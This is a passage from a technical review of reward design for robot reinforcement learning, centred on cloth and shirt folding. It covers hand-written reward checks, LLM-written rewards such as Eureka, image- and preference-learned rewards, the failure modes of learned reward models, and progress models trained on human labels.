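| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts weights until one algorithm works |
| Incomplete description | A publication omits the time limit or discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing one of the others is a reason to look more closely.

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely were in this group, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. However, one team reported that its racing car failed to take the best line through the track partly because the reward kept it in the centre.

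To check how the rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

For the risk check, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward than driving. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would earn more for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real road safety is not a fair standard for it.

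A laundry could do the same calculation. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for a folded shirt, −10 for a torn one and 0 for leaving the shirt alone. If p is the probability of success, folding breaks even when p − 10(1 − p) = 0, so p = 10/11. This reward favours folding even if the robot tears almost one shirt in 11. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would require a penalty of 9,999.

Designers have reason to avoid penalties that large, since an untrained policy fails so often that it may learn to do nothing to avoid them. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Folding robots that begin with human demonstrations can already use the first remedy.

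All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept this method for tuning a separate shaping reward and for correcting a task description that a policy's behaviour has shown to be wrong. The second case occurred in the experiments by Matas and colleagues, where a crumpled towel led them to add a condition they had wanted all along.

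*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the checks are hard to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. The criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, because the designer has to think of a bad behaviour before checking whether the reward encourages it. But to compare a crash with a parked car, the designer only has to add up the rewards for each.

### Checking a reward before training

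Two recent studies tested a tool that automates such comparisons. A person watches pairs of recorded attempts and picks the better one in each pair, and the tool measures how often the reward ranks the pair the same way. If there are no ties, the score is the number of matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, so a reward that matches the person's choice on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked a reward that led to good policies 41 per cent more often when they had the score, and they reported a lower mental workload.

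Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 11 practitioners the eight terms of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and asked them to set the weights. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, the preferred clip in each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six of them also saw the agreement score.

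| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landing success of the trained policies | 20% | 63% |

The difference in landing success was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The group without the score had five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which almost certainly means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did.

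With this approach, a laundry supervisor could compare videos of folded shirts without knowing anything about rewards, and the designer could find some faults before a day of training. But the score covers only the attempts in the videos. If none shows a scrunched towel, a reward that favours scrunching could still get a perfect score.

### Reward as one of several hand-tuned parts

A better reward may not be enough on its own. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argue that the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning widely in robotics is the manual work of "environment shaping". This means adjusting everything around the learning algorithm until the task becomes learnable, including the reward, observations, form of the actions, starting states, goals and conditions that end an episode early.

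They took three simulated robots from a standard set of tasks, replaced one hand-designed part at a time with a plain version, and trained again. They tested all the resulting policies in an environment without any of the hand-designed parts. Scores are comparable only within a column, and higher is better:

| Part replaced | Robot hand turning an object | Walking humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
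| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Dense reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early ending | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

For the humanoid, replacing the dense reward with a sparse one lowered the score by about 31 per cent, while using plain actions or plain observations lowered it by 99 per cent or more. The robot hand scored nothing without its dense reward, and also when every episode began in the same state. How much the reward matters therefore depends heavily on the task and on the designer's other choices.

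The parts also affect one another. Park and colleagues simulated a designer who changes one part at a time and keeps each change that helps. In all three tasks, this designer could get stuck with a poor combination that no single change would improve, and escaping could require changing as many as four parts at once. Someone who tries only new rewards might therefore give up on a reward that would have worked with different actions.

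The cloth experiments contain plenty of environment shaping, such as the tea-towel robot's ready-made folding actions. But Park and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the task, so they leave out the question of what counts as a neatly folded shirt.

### From a grid to a shirt

None of these studies observed anyone designing a folding reward. The tendency to score each state separately probably applies to folding too, because it comes from how people think about rewards, and dividing a folding reward into stages encourages it. The percentages don't transfer, because participants in Hungry Thirsty received an exact definition of success and the researchers could calculate the best policy for every reward. Designers of folding rewards have neither advantage, so nobody can say what share of published folding rewards have a best policy that folds badly.

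Trial and error is also much slower with cloth. Each deep learning run in Hungry Thirsty took 3 to 11 minutes, whereas each towel experiment by Matas and colleagues took about a day. Trying four rewards would take about four days, even without repeating runs to rule out chance. Language models can now do some of this work, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no clear benefit from most of the 30 design choices it tested for such systems.

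## Rewards written by language models or learned from images

Trying four rewards for folding a towel can take a designer four days, which is a good reason to automate the work. A language model can write the reward as code, or a neural network can learn it from photographs of finished folds or from comparisons between attempts. People still have to judge what counts as a good fold, but they express that judgement differently for each method.

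### How Eureka writes a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a language model that can write computer code, to design rewards for simulated robots. Their system gives GPT-4 a description of the task in words and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions. It then runs a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each as a short program.
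2. The system trains a policy on each reward and scores the policy with a separate task metric.
3. It picks the reward whose policy scored best and lists the values of every term in that reward, and of the task metric, at several points during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward with this list and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 programs, so a task could take 400 training runs. Programs that crash do little harm, because at least one of the first 16 worked in every environment. The list of values matters more, because the average normalized score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent when GPT-4 received only the task metric. The list shows which terms stayed flat throughout training and are therefore obvious candidates for change, which a low final score doesn't reveal.

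One published example is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this term with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest at contact. The revision also subtracted a penalty for spinning the object at a speed ω above 0.5:

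penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

This penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5, which is the opposite of what its name in the code suggests. A search that selects rewards by the task metric can keep a mistake like this if the policy still scores well.

### The comparison with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with the ones supplied with the benchmarks, which the researchers who designed the tasks had written. They report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent. In their detailed results, they report that it matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are 83 per cent of the 29, so the 83 per cent figure seems to include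 ties.

For the nine tasks, the normalized score is

(Eureka's score − success-only score) / |expert's score − success-only score|

where each score is the task metric of a policy trained on that reward, and the "success-only" reward is the task metric itself. If the success-only reward leads to a score of 2, the expert's to 6 and Eureka's to 8, the normalized score is 1.5. For the other 20 tasks, Ma and colleagues compared success rates directly.

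The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage in one way, because the benchmark designers had tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards. But Eureka also chose from up to 400 candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison, and few human designers are likely to have tried that many. The result therefore shows that a large search with GPT-4 can beat published rewards, but not that GPT-4 would beat an expert who had the same number of training runs. Using a second round also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts.

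Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward written by Eureka. They then continued training it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin, and the hand learned to spin the pen for many consecutive cycles. If either stage was left out, the hand could not complete a single cycle. Both stages used the same reward, so the difference came from the order of training, which people had chosen.

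### State, simulation and a task metric

Generated reward code needs variables to read, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume privileged state. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that a cloth-folding reward has to track many points on the cloth, and these points can change from one fold to another.

The search also needs fast simulation. Eureka used a simulator that runs on graphics cards and can speed up training by up to a thousand times. If each run took a day, as in the towel experiments, 400 runs would take more than a year.

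Finally, someone must write the task metric beforehand. For the 20 tasks in the second benchmark, the metric returned success or failure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls the dependence on a metric a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. For a shirt, whoever writes the metric would have to make most of the difficult decisions about sleeves, layers and creases.

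Ma and colleagues accept that a metric may not match what people want. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments that replaced the automatic feedback. Twenty people then watched videos of the resulting policy and of one trained on the original Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it made the humanoid run somewhat slower. A laundry supervisor could comment on folds in the same way, but would have to do it after every round of training.

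### Successors that also judge the result

Later systems change parts of this loop. *RDA* (2026) examines recordings of the robot's attempts to find where they fail, instead of relying on statistics about the reward terms. Its main baseline is Eureka, rerun with GPT-5. The prompt for that rerun still includes the success condition, so GPT-5 did not have to define success.

*MLREF* (2026) reuses modules from reward functions and compares its method with Eureka and RF-Agent, a system that searches a tree of possible rewards. RF-Agent got 80 training runs in this comparison, as many as one Eureka search uses. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these training runs by giving its language model the result of a single attempt after each revision. This takes much less computation but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

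Other systems also let the language model judge success. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes CARD, in which the language model judges whether the robot's behaviour matches the goal. In a Eureka-style experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra first builds the simulated task and an evaluator, then revises the reward. This search had only two rounds of two candidates, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do with 400 candidates.

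If the same model writes the evaluator and the reward, a person may never specify what a neat fold is. If the model left creases out of the evaluator, creased shirts would pass, and someone would have to look at the shirts to notice the omission because it wouldn't show up in the scores.

### Learning success from photographs

People can often recognize a good result without being able to specify its conditions. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this ability to train a real robot arm. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of successful outcomes. A classifier, a neural network that sorts images into successes and failures, then estimated the probability p that a new camera image showed success.

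The basic reward is log p. It is about −4.6 when p is 0.01, about −0.7 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 1. If p rises gradually as the robot approaches its goal, the robot earns some credit for partial progress. But a neural network's output can change abruptly, so Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. This tends to make p change more smoothly.

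A classifier that stays fixed while the robot learns is easy to exploit. Suppose a designer trains one to tell draped cloths from cloths lying flat on the table. The classifier could do this by checking for a cloth-coloured area near the top of the image. While learning, the robot produces thousands of images that belong to neither group, some of which may show it holding a crumpled cloth close to the camera. If the classifier gives those images a high p, reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to them more frequent. Singh and colleagues note that a fixed classifier can avoid this only if its failure examples cover the full range of states.

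The remedy is to keep retraining the classifier with the robot's own images as failure examples. Once the robot starts holding the cloth up to the camera, those images join the failure examples and their p falls. The robot then has to do something else to earn reward. Some of its images will show real successes, and the method labels those as failures too. But they resemble the 80 example images, which the classifier is still trained to label as successes, so they keep a higher reward than images that resemble none of the examples.

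VICE, an earlier version of this method, typically needed about 50,000 example images when it worked from camera images. Singh and colleagues reduced this number by asking a person questions during training. At fixed intervals, their system shows the person the image with the highest p since the last question and asks whether it shows success. A policy can exploit only failures that get a high p, so those are the errors most worth correcting. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well.

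### Draping a cloth over a box

In the cloth task, the robot started with a cloth in its gripper above a box and had to drape it smoothly, without crumpling or wrinkling it. Training took 25,000 steps, or about four hours, and the person answered 50 questions. The other tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster and to put a book in an empty slot on a shelf. Success rates are from ten trials:

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Robot's images as failures | Questions only | Both |
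|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelve a book | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The number of questions applies only to the last two columns. For draping, using the robot's images as failures worked in every trial without any questions, so the 50 answers made no measurable difference. The answers mattered more for the mug and the book, where only combining them with the failure images worked in every trial.

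Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for draping, based on the gripper's distance from a goal position. The robot moved the gripper straight to the goal, but no straight path can drape the cloth over the box.

With this method, a person applies their judgement by choosing example images and answering the questions. They can reject a crumpled cloth without deciding how deep a wrinkle has to be to count as a flaw. But the classifier worked from images of 84 by 84 pixels. If such an image covered 60 cm of table, each pixel would be about 7 mm wide, and a narrow crease might not show up at all, in which case further questions would not help the classifier detect it.

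### Learning a reward from comparisons

A yes-or-no answer gives little guidance early in training, when every attempt is a failure. A person may still be able to say which of two failures is better. Preference-based methods turn such choices into a reward by training a network that gives each image a number r. For images A and B, the predicted probability that a judge prefers B is

P(B preferred) = exp(r_B) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

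The loss for the pair is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice. Suppose the network gives 0.2 to a crumpled towel and 0.8 to a half-folded one. It predicts that the judge will choose the half-fold with probability 0.65. If the judge does, the loss is 0.44. If the judge chooses the crumpled towel, the loss is 1.04, and training moves the two numbers closer together or reverses their order. To compare recordings instead of single images, the method adds up r over each recording.

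The loss depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so adding 5 to every reward would leave it unchanged. But if finishing the fold ends the episode, adding 5 could make holding a half-fold the best policy. The comparisons can't determine a suitable constant, so the designer still has to choose one or give every episode the same length.

Each comparison also carries little information. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study that used about a thousand human comparisons even for simulated tasks without camera images.

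### Letting a vision-language model compare the folds

Wang and colleagues replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. A person writes only the goal, such as "fold the cloth diagonally from top left corner to bottom right corner". While the robot trains, the system stores camera images and picks random pairs. It prompts the vision-language model to describe both images and compare them with the goal, then to use this analysis to choose the first image, the second image or "no difference". The system discards pairs with no difference and trains the reward network on the remaining choices. It then recalculates the rewards for all the robot's stored experience and continues training the policy.

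The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including cloth folding, which was easier than it would be on a real table. The gripper already held a corner of the cloth, and each action only specified where to put it. The policy also received the exact positions of 64 points on the cloth, although the reward network used images alone. Gemini-Pro, the vision-language model used for the other tasks, did poorly on cloth, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V instead. A usage limit restricted them to 500 comparisons, while the other tasks had between 10,000 and 20,000.

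*RL-VLM-F* outperformed the other image-based methods on every task. One of these used the same vision-language model to score single images from 0 to 1. On a drawer-opening task, the reward learned from those scores stayed at zero, probably because the model had scored most images 0. Other methods measured how closely an image matched the goal sentence, and they solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole.

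Wang and colleagues also trained policies on comparisons calculated from each benchmark's hand-written reward. *RL-VLM-F* matched or beat these policies on six tasks, but not on cloth folding. There, *RL-VLM-F* left the cloth closer to a diagonal fold than the other image-based methods did, but Wang and colleagues measured folding by return and did not report how many folds succeeded.

They also checked the vision-language model's choices against the benchmark rewards. Correct choices outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and errors were generally rarer when the two images differed more in progress. This makes neatness difficult to judge, because two nearly finished folds that differ by one crease are hard to tell apart. The trend was also clearest on three tasks that didn't involve cloth. Because the benchmark rewards are hand-written, the check measures agreement with a designer's formula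 rather than with people who fold laundry.

Each comparison used one image of each state, so even a perfect judge of images could miss a fold that caught only the top layer.

Errors in the choices can also grow later in training. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that a wrong choice distorts the learned reward, which distorts the estimated returns and then the policy. Its method therefore trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward network. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language reward models can also give contradictory rewards to the same attempt when someone paraphrases the instruction.

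### General reward models

*RL-VLM-F* trains a new reward network for each task. More recent projects train one model to provide rewards for many tasks and robots. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, adapts a vision-language model to estimate progress, detect completion and compare images.

Liang and colleagues trained a model called Robometer on more than a million recordings, which cover 21 kinds of robot and include failed attempts. They built comparisons from these recordings without new human labels. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one at the same task, a recording that matches the instruction ranks above one of a different task, and an attempt that moves forward ranks above a copy with part of it reversed. Most of the human judgement therefore comes from the original data, where someone demonstrated a task or marked an attempt as a failure.

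In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. The models scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these scores with ones that people had checked. No model did well across all the tasks. The researchers' own model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest error overall. Its rewards led to better policies on a real robot than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human rewards still worked better.

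They also compared kinds of learned reward on three simulated tasks. Training was much slower with a network that learned to predict success or failure than with one that learned a five-point progress score, although the simulator's exact success signal worked well. Reward models with smaller average errors led to better policies on these tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that a designer could test a reward model on recorded attempts before using it for training.

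### A learned reward that favours the wrong drawer

A reward model can do well on such a test and still teach the wrong behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They started with a policy that sometimes succeeded and trained it for a further 5,040 attempts on each reward, repeating the training several times. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and did not open the middle one.

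| | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer's reward | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change with RoboReward-8B's reward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Change with the simulator's success test | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failure |
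|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's success test | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Judged by success rate alone, training on Robometer's reward appeared to be working. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success from the starting policy's attempts higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, this fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. The overall figure hid this problem because most failed attempts hardly moved anything and were easy to score low.

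The average scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Many training methods maximize reward but penalize the policy for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any outcome whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more frequent. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt earns exactly the average for its type, which works out at 0.18 for the remaining failures. With β = 1, successes rise from 17 to 23 per cent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 18 per cent. Wrong-object failures don't need to score higher than successes, because both can replace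 the low-scoring failures.

Pushing the policy harder towards high rewards can lower its success rate. This happened in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, when some training runs concentrated on the highest scores, many of which belonged to failures involving the wrong object.

### Checking and repairing a learned reward

This rule can predict the problem before training. Luo and colleagues suggest running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing the average reward for each outcome. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, and a person could label that many from video. The predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

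Luo and colleagues used a task in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the relevant comparison was between correct and incorrect stacks. The researchers predicted that Robometer's reward would increase incorrect stacks in one of three arrangements. Incorrect stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

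None of these experiments involved cloth, but a designer could run the same check with one-layer folds in place of wrong drawers. A reward model using an overhead camera may well score a one-layer fold far above a crumpled shirt. If so, training would probably make one-layer folds more common along with proper ones, and a designer who tracked only the success rate would miss this because that rate would also rise.

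Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned almost no extra reward. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's success test.

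The repair would be hard to apply to a shirt, because a misplaced sleeve or layer is part of the same object as the rest of the fold, and moving it back would also move the fabric around it. Luo and colleagues also suggest training reward models on failures that closely resemble successes, which suits cloth better. For folding, that would mean recording one-layer folds, bunched sleeves and creased shirts, and having people label them as failures.

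## Progress models and human labels on real garments

A progress model is a network that estimates from camera images how far a task has advanced. To train one for folding, a team records people folding shirts with a remote-controlled robot and labels every frame with a number between 0 and 1. These labels define what counts as progress, and the simplest way of assigning them works badly for shirts.

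### Elapsed time as a measure of progress

The simplest method is to label each frame with the share of the recording that has passed. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can work for picking up a cup, which takes about the same time on every attempt, but not for folding a shirt. Suppose two people each need 40 seconds to fold a shirt once it is flat, but the first takes 10 seconds to flatten it and the second, whose shirt is tangled, takes 160. The flat shirt is labelled 10/50 = 0.2 in the first recording and 160/200 = 0.8 in the second. The paper gives this same range for the labels that a fully flattened shirt can receive. A network trained on them is given contradictory labels for nearly identical images.

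Their remedy starts with people. Annotators watch the overhead video and note the first and last frame of each subtask, such as flattening. The team then calculates the average share of the time that each subtask takes across all recordings, and labels each frame as follows:

progress = average shares of all earlier subtasks + average share of this subtask × fraction of this subtask completed

If three subtasks take 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time on average, a frame halfway through the second gets a progress value of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, whether the person spent ten seconds on that subtask or a minute.

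Chen and colleagues wrote two annotation protocols. One divides the task into five subtasks and the other into eight. These are the eight, with the progress value at the end of each:

| Subtask | Average share of the time | Progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt and move it to the centre | 9% | 0.09 |
| Flatten it | 26% | 0.35 |
| Fold the near side | 15% | 0.50 |
| Fold the far side | 13% | 0.63 |
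| Rotate the shirt by 90 degrees | 8% | 0.71 |
| Fold the bottom | 9% | 0.80 |
| Make the last fold | 9% | 0.89 |
| Put the shirt in the corner | 11% | 1.00 |

The shorter protocol also puts a flat shirt at 0.35, although the team applied it to different recordings.

These values depend on time, not quality, so the label still reaches 0.50 when the near side is folded crookedly. The annotators discarded any recording that lacked one of the subtasks, and the team excluded recordings with serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, but a small crease would not have been enough to exclude a recording. The protocol also commits the model to one way of folding, and none of the eight subtasks matches the left-to-right fold in *GarmentTracking*.

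### Finding the stage first

SARM splits the estimate between two networks. The first calculates a probability for each subtask and picks the most likely one. The second takes that choice as an input and estimates how much of the subtask is complete. The formula above then combines the two results into one number. Both networks receive the robot's joint angles and nine images from the overhead camera, which are the first image of the episode and eight more taken one second apart.

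People who demonstrate a fold seldom ruin it halfway, so progress in their recordings almost always rises. A network trained only on these recordings may fail to detect when a robot undoes its own work. ReWiND, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by appending earlier frames in reverse order to a training sequence, so that the shirt appears to unfold. Chen and colleagues adopted the same technique.

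They tested the models on 36 attempts by a real robot, of which 12 had succeeded, 12 had partly succeeded and 12 had failed. They classified an attempt as a success if the estimated progress ended above 0.8 and averaged more than 0.6 over the last third. For the rest, they drew the line between partial success and failure at the median. The score is the number of correct classifications minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36:

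| Model | Successes recognized | Partial successes recognized | Failures recognized | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.94 |
| SARM with altered brightness | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0.78 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0.67 |
| ReWiND | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.94 means 35 correct classifications, and 0.50 means 27. The attempts came from the team's own robot, running policies trained on the team's recordings, so the scores may be lower in a laundry with other garments and lighting.

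In one failed attempt, the robot had nearly finished folding a shirt when it crumpled it, and it then put the crumpled shirt in the corner. ReWiND assigned high progress to this final state, presumably because a shirt in the corner has usually been folded. SARM's estimate followed the shirt's actual state. If a designer used ReWiND's estimate as a reward, a robot could earn a high reward by putting crumpled shirts in the corner.

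### Copying the parts that make progress

Chen and colleagues used SARM mainly to improve imitation. In plain imitation, the policy learns to copy every recorded action, and a fumble counts as much as a clean fold. Their version gives each short piece of a recording a weight, based on how much the estimated progress changes over the next 25 actions, or about 0.8 seconds:

- If progress rises by more than 0.01, the weight is 1.
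- If it rises by less than that, the weight lies between 0 and 1, depending on how the gain compares with the average.
- If it falls, the weight is 0.

A person who gained exactly 0.01 in every such interval would finish in about 83 seconds. Only about 5 per cent of the demonstrations were that fast.

This method copies people more selectively, so the robot cannot discover a better fold than they demonstrated. It is not full reinforcement learning, because the robot never receives a reward for the result of an action it tried. Chen and colleagues also used SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation where an arm picks up a cube.

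The weights favour speed because the progress labels come from average times. A demonstrator who stops for three seconds to smooth out a crease may gain almost no progress in that time. The policy would then learn little from the smoothing, even though customers might prefer the slower demonstrator's work.

The team collected 200 hours of demonstrations and used them to fine-tune π0, a general robot policy from Physical Intelligence. The robot had three minutes to fold a shirt that started flat and five minutes for one that started crumpled in a box. Each result comes from 12 trials, four with each of three shirts:

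| Training | Starting flat | Starting crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all 200 hours | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Plain imitation of the 20 hours of demonstrations that took under two minutes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Imitation weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Imitation weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

Discarding slow recordings produced most of the improvement over plain imitation for shirts that started flat, but did not help with crumpled shirts. Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot has to judge whether a crumpled shirt is flat enough before it starts folding, and that choosing recordings by their length does not teach this. With 12 trials per policy, SARM's lead over ReWiND could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain its larger lead over plain imitation.

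A trial counted as a success if the robot folded the shirt "neatly" and put it in the corner in time. Someone had to look at the shirt to decide this, and SARM played no part.

### Learning from accepted and rejected folds

Physical Intelligence puts the human verdict into the training itself. Amin and colleagues call their method RECAP, and it trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces motor commands. It repeats three steps:

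1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The team trains a value model on all the recordings so far.
3. The team retrains the policy on the same recordings, with an extra input that tells it whether the value model rated each action as better or worse than a set standard.

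The reward needs only the label:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed one, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step.

The constant C sets the trade-off between time and the chance that a fold is accepted. Suppose C is 10,000 and the robot could spend 500 extra steps, or ten seconds, smoothing the shirt. Those steps reduce the total reward by 500, so smoothing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 5 percentage points. If C were 2,000, it would have to raise the chance by more than 25 points. Amin and colleagues chose C so that failed attempts would have low values. A laundry might choose it based on how long a customer would wait for a better fold.

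Changes in the value model's estimate of the steps left give the advantage of the robot's actions. Say the model estimates 4,000 remaining steps. The robot then acts for one second, which is 50 steps, and the estimate falls to 3,900. The advantage is

−50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50

because the robot got 100 steps closer at a cost of 50. If it had dropped a sleeve and the estimate had risen to 4,200, the advantage would have been −250.

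The team compares this number with a threshold for the task to label each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy receives these labels during training and learns to produce both kinds of action. The team then runs it with the positive label. This method, called advantage conditioning, labels mistakes so that the policy can learn from them too, whereas SARM's weighting drops any piece of a recording in which progress falls. When an expert takes over, the team always labels the expert's actions positive, which assumes that experts correct well. *Learning to Fold* (2026), the report on a prizewinning competition system, describes a similar use of advantages.

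Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on three laundry tasks. Throughput is the number of successful folds per hour:

| Task | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts from a basket | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Over 90% success after one round, and 50% more throughput after two |
| Eleven kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded correctly and stacked within 500 seconds | Under 90% success, with about half as many failures and more than twice the throughput |
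| One orange T-shirt that starts flat | Folded within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up | 97% success after two rounds |

For the first task, the robots made 300 attempts per round without human correction, so the gains came from the labels alone. Two other ways of updating the policy with the same recordings produced far lower throughput.

The third task is the most informative about specifying a reward. The team laid the shirt down in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. A reward based on the shirt's outline would hardly distinguish this fold from one with the collar facing up. Instead of writing a formula for the collar, people rejected the folds that left it facing down, and the robot learned to fold the shirt with the collar up without new demonstrations or corrections.

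But this took two rounds of 600 attempts. At up to 200 seconds per attempt, that is up to 67 hours of robot time for one rule, one shirt and one starting position. A yes-or-no label also doesn't identify the fault. A shirt with its collar down and a crease across the front gets the same −C as a shirt with either fault alone, so the value model can separate the two faults only by comparing many attempts.

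To measure success rates, human raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combined their answers into a single label. Someone therefore still had to choose the aspects and how to combine the answers. The robot will also keep any fault that raters overlook. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on people for labels, corrections and setting up the next attempt.

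### One demonstration and a confidence gate

Collecting 200 hours of demonstrations is expensive, and a laundry that wants a different fold might need new ones. *RARM* (Pengzhi Yang, Xinyu Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from one successful demonstration. Its model compares two short video clips and scores how well they match. The model learned this from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot recordings.

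While the robot works, the model compares its last few frames with every clip in the demonstration. It estimates progress from the position of the best match, so a clip from 60 per cent of the way through gives 0.6. SARM was designed to replace this elapsed-time labelling, but here there is only one recording, so its labels cannot conflict with those of another.

The best match can still be a bad match. A crumpled shirt has to resemble some clip more than the others, even if it resembles none of them closely. The model therefore has a confidence gate, which ignores a match unless its score passes a threshold. Each clip in the demonstration has its own threshold:

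threshold = the clip's highest score against clips from its own demonstration − 0.5

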